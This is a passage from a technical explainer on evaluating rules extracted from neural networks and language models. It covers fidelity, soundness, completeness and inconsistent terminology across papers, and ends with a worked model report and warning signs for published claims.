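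A separate test of resistance to noise gives a fidelity of 98.2% without noise. This figure covers only the inputs on which a rule fires and gives the true label. Since the rules are right on all of these inputs, with two classes the figure is the network's accuracy on them. It is not comparable with the 91.8% because it excludes every input that the rules got wrong.

The same test includes mathematical certificates that noise can't change the answer for a given input. At one noise level, they cover 42.7% of these inputs for the rules and 16.0% for the network. Each certificate concerns the stability of either the rules or the network alone, so it doesn't show, as a soundness proof would, that the rules agree with the network.

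A reader can also check whether a paper's figures add up. When a fallback handles the inputs that no rule covers,

total accuracy = coverage × accuracy on covered inputs + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on uncovered inputs

In one configuration for predicting income, the rules cover 95.8% of test inputs and are right on 85.3% of those, and the total accuracy is 82.0%. To match that total, the fallback tree would have to be right on only about 7% of the remaining inputs. In a two-class task, reversing its answers would make it right on about 93%. The three published figures therefore probably don't describe the same rules on the same inputs.

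### Rules from language models

Researchers have recently begun to extract rules from transformer language models, where the inputs are texts and rules need a vocabulary of concepts. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. In one example, a text is classified as positive only if the concepts "bad" and "worse" are absent.

On six two-class tasks, the rules agreed with the original classifier on an average of 88.8% of inputs when they used concept values from the classifier itself. The researchers then trained a separate network, called a reader, to predict these values from the text, and average fidelity rose to 91.1%. It rose to 93.3% when they also trained the reader on the classifier's decisions. The rules stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the reader. The 93.3% therefore measures the rules and the reader together, and inspecting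 the rules alone leaves out part of the system. A soundness proof for texts would also have to cover the reader.

An average can also hide large differences between datasets. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge texts, for example by deciding whether they are harmful. For one such judge, GraniteGuardian 3.2, fidelity averaged about 85% over five datasets, but it was 98% on one and 71% on another. An existing method matched the 71% but did worse on the other four datasets.

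Other rules describe only part of the model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules that predict features in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. *AILA* (2025), a paper on making language models interpretable by design, gives two examples from GPT-2 Small. One links a Canadian city and the word "speaks" to "English", and the other makes an exception for Montreal. Simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but others were hard to describe concisely. Even a perfect rule for one feature would not show how often a rule set predicts the model's next word.

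### The same word with different meanings

Several terms in this field have more than one meaning, so a reader should look for the definition or formula behind each figure.

| Term | Meaning | Where it has this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the rules entail everything the network outputs | Tena Cucala and colleagues |
| Completeness | the share of inputs on which a rule fires | El Mekkaoui and colleagues; Vilone and Longo |
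| Correctness | agreement with the true labels | El Mekkaoui and colleagues |
| Correctness | the network outputs whatever the rules predict | Wurm |
| Consistency | rules from different training sessions classify inputs alike | Zhou; El Mekkaoui and colleagues |
| Consistency | at least one network obeys all the rules | Wurm |
| Consistency | accuracy is similar in every part of a cross-validation test | *xDNN(ASP)* |

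Wurm avoids "fidelity" and "completeness" because, he says, they often refer to agreement with the training data rather than with the network. But Zhou, whom he cites, defines fidelity as agreement with the network, and so do El Mekkaoui and colleagues. Wurm's replacements, "consistent" and "exhaustive", also mean something different, because they don't refer to a particular network.

The choice of definition can change which rule set looks best. Vilone and Longo compared rule sets from five extraction methods that treat the model as a black box. An earlier comparison, *A comparative analysis of rule-based, model-agnostic methods for explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), applied six measures to four methods and concluded that the measures can help identify the better methods. But a ranking depends on which measures it includes and how it weights them. For example, if completeness means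 input coverage, set C scores higher than set D, although C is unsound and D is faithful.

"Soundness" and "completeness" have another meaning in studies of how people understand explanations. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, call an explanation sound to the extent that each part describes the underlying system truthfully, and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system. Their example of reduced soundness is an explanation that uses rules when the system adds up weighted features. By this standard, set D is not fully sound, because the example unit adds weights instead of applying rules. Set D still meets the logical definition, which compares only the outputs.

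One study tested explanations of a music recommender on 17 people. The soundest version showed trees from the set of 100 decision trees that chose the songs. A less sound version showed a single tree fitted to that set's outputs, and the least sound version showed a tree with only one question. The more complete versions also gave other information, such as the system's confidence in each choice and more of the listeners whose tastes it had used.

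People who received the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding the system. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but that very low soundness made people trust the explanations less. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 17 people divided among four versions. The study also doesn't show that an incomplete rule set is worse than an unsound one, because it varied how much people learned about the system, not which outputs a set of rules captured.

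### A model report

A good report shows which claims the tester proved, which rest on a sample, and which are false. Set C, for example, passes one exact test and fails another. Suppose the tester also draws 1,000 inputs from a population of customers in which each of a, b, c and d is independently 1 with probability 0.1, and the rules agree with the unit on 927 of those inputs.

| Item | Entry for set C |
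|---|---|
| Network | one unit with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 for a, b, c and d and a bias of −3; the output is 1 if the weighted sum plus the bias is at least 0 |
| Input domain | all sixteen combinations of 0 and 1 |
| Rules | if a, then 1; if b and c and d, then 1 |
| Default class | 0 |
| Background logic | propositional rules without negation, in no particular order, applied once |
| Background theory | none |
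| Fidelity with all inputs equally likely | 15/16, or 93.75%; exact, so no interval; baseline 50% |
| Fidelity on customer inputs | 92.7% of 1,000 draws; 95% interval from 91.1% to 94.3% |
| Agreement by network output, all inputs equally likely | 8/8 where the unit outputs 1; 7/8 where it outputs 0 |
| Soundness | no; on 1000 the first rule concludes 1 and the unit outputs 0; the second rule is sound |
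| Completeness | yes; when neither rule fires, 2a + b + c + d is at most 2 |
| Input coverage | 9/16 |
| Size | two rules, four conditions |

The first entry should identify the exact network, for example by its weights or a fixed version of its file. If retraining raised the weight on a from 2 to 3, set C would become sound, and the entries for fidelity and for agreement by network output would change too.

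Set C and the unit differ only on the input 1000, so every disagreement in the sample of customer inputs must be on that input. This shows that 1000 occurs in practice, so the tester can't make set C sound by assuming a background theory that excludes it.

A report on a larger network should also give the decision threshold and the number of rules the tester proved, refuted or left undecided within the time limit. If nobody has tested completeness, the report should list it as "unknown", because readers may otherwise assume that the rules describe everything the network does.

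### Warning signs in published claims

- The paper infers high fidelity from similar accuracies, without comparing individual outputs.
- A fidelity figure has no stated input distribution, or covers only inputs on which a rule fired or was right.
- The paper reports completeness as a percentage of all inputs, which probably means input coverage.
- The paper calls the rules sound or faithful but gives no proof, or doesn't define the logic and the possible inputs.
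- A proof concerns only the rules, for example that they never contradict each other or that noise doesn't change their answers.
- The rules come from a smaller copy of the network, and the paper doesn't measure their agreement with the original.
- The paper reports a short rule list but doesn't mention how often a default class or another model supplies the answer.
- Coverage, accuracy on covered inputs and total accuracy imply an implausible result for the remaining inputs.
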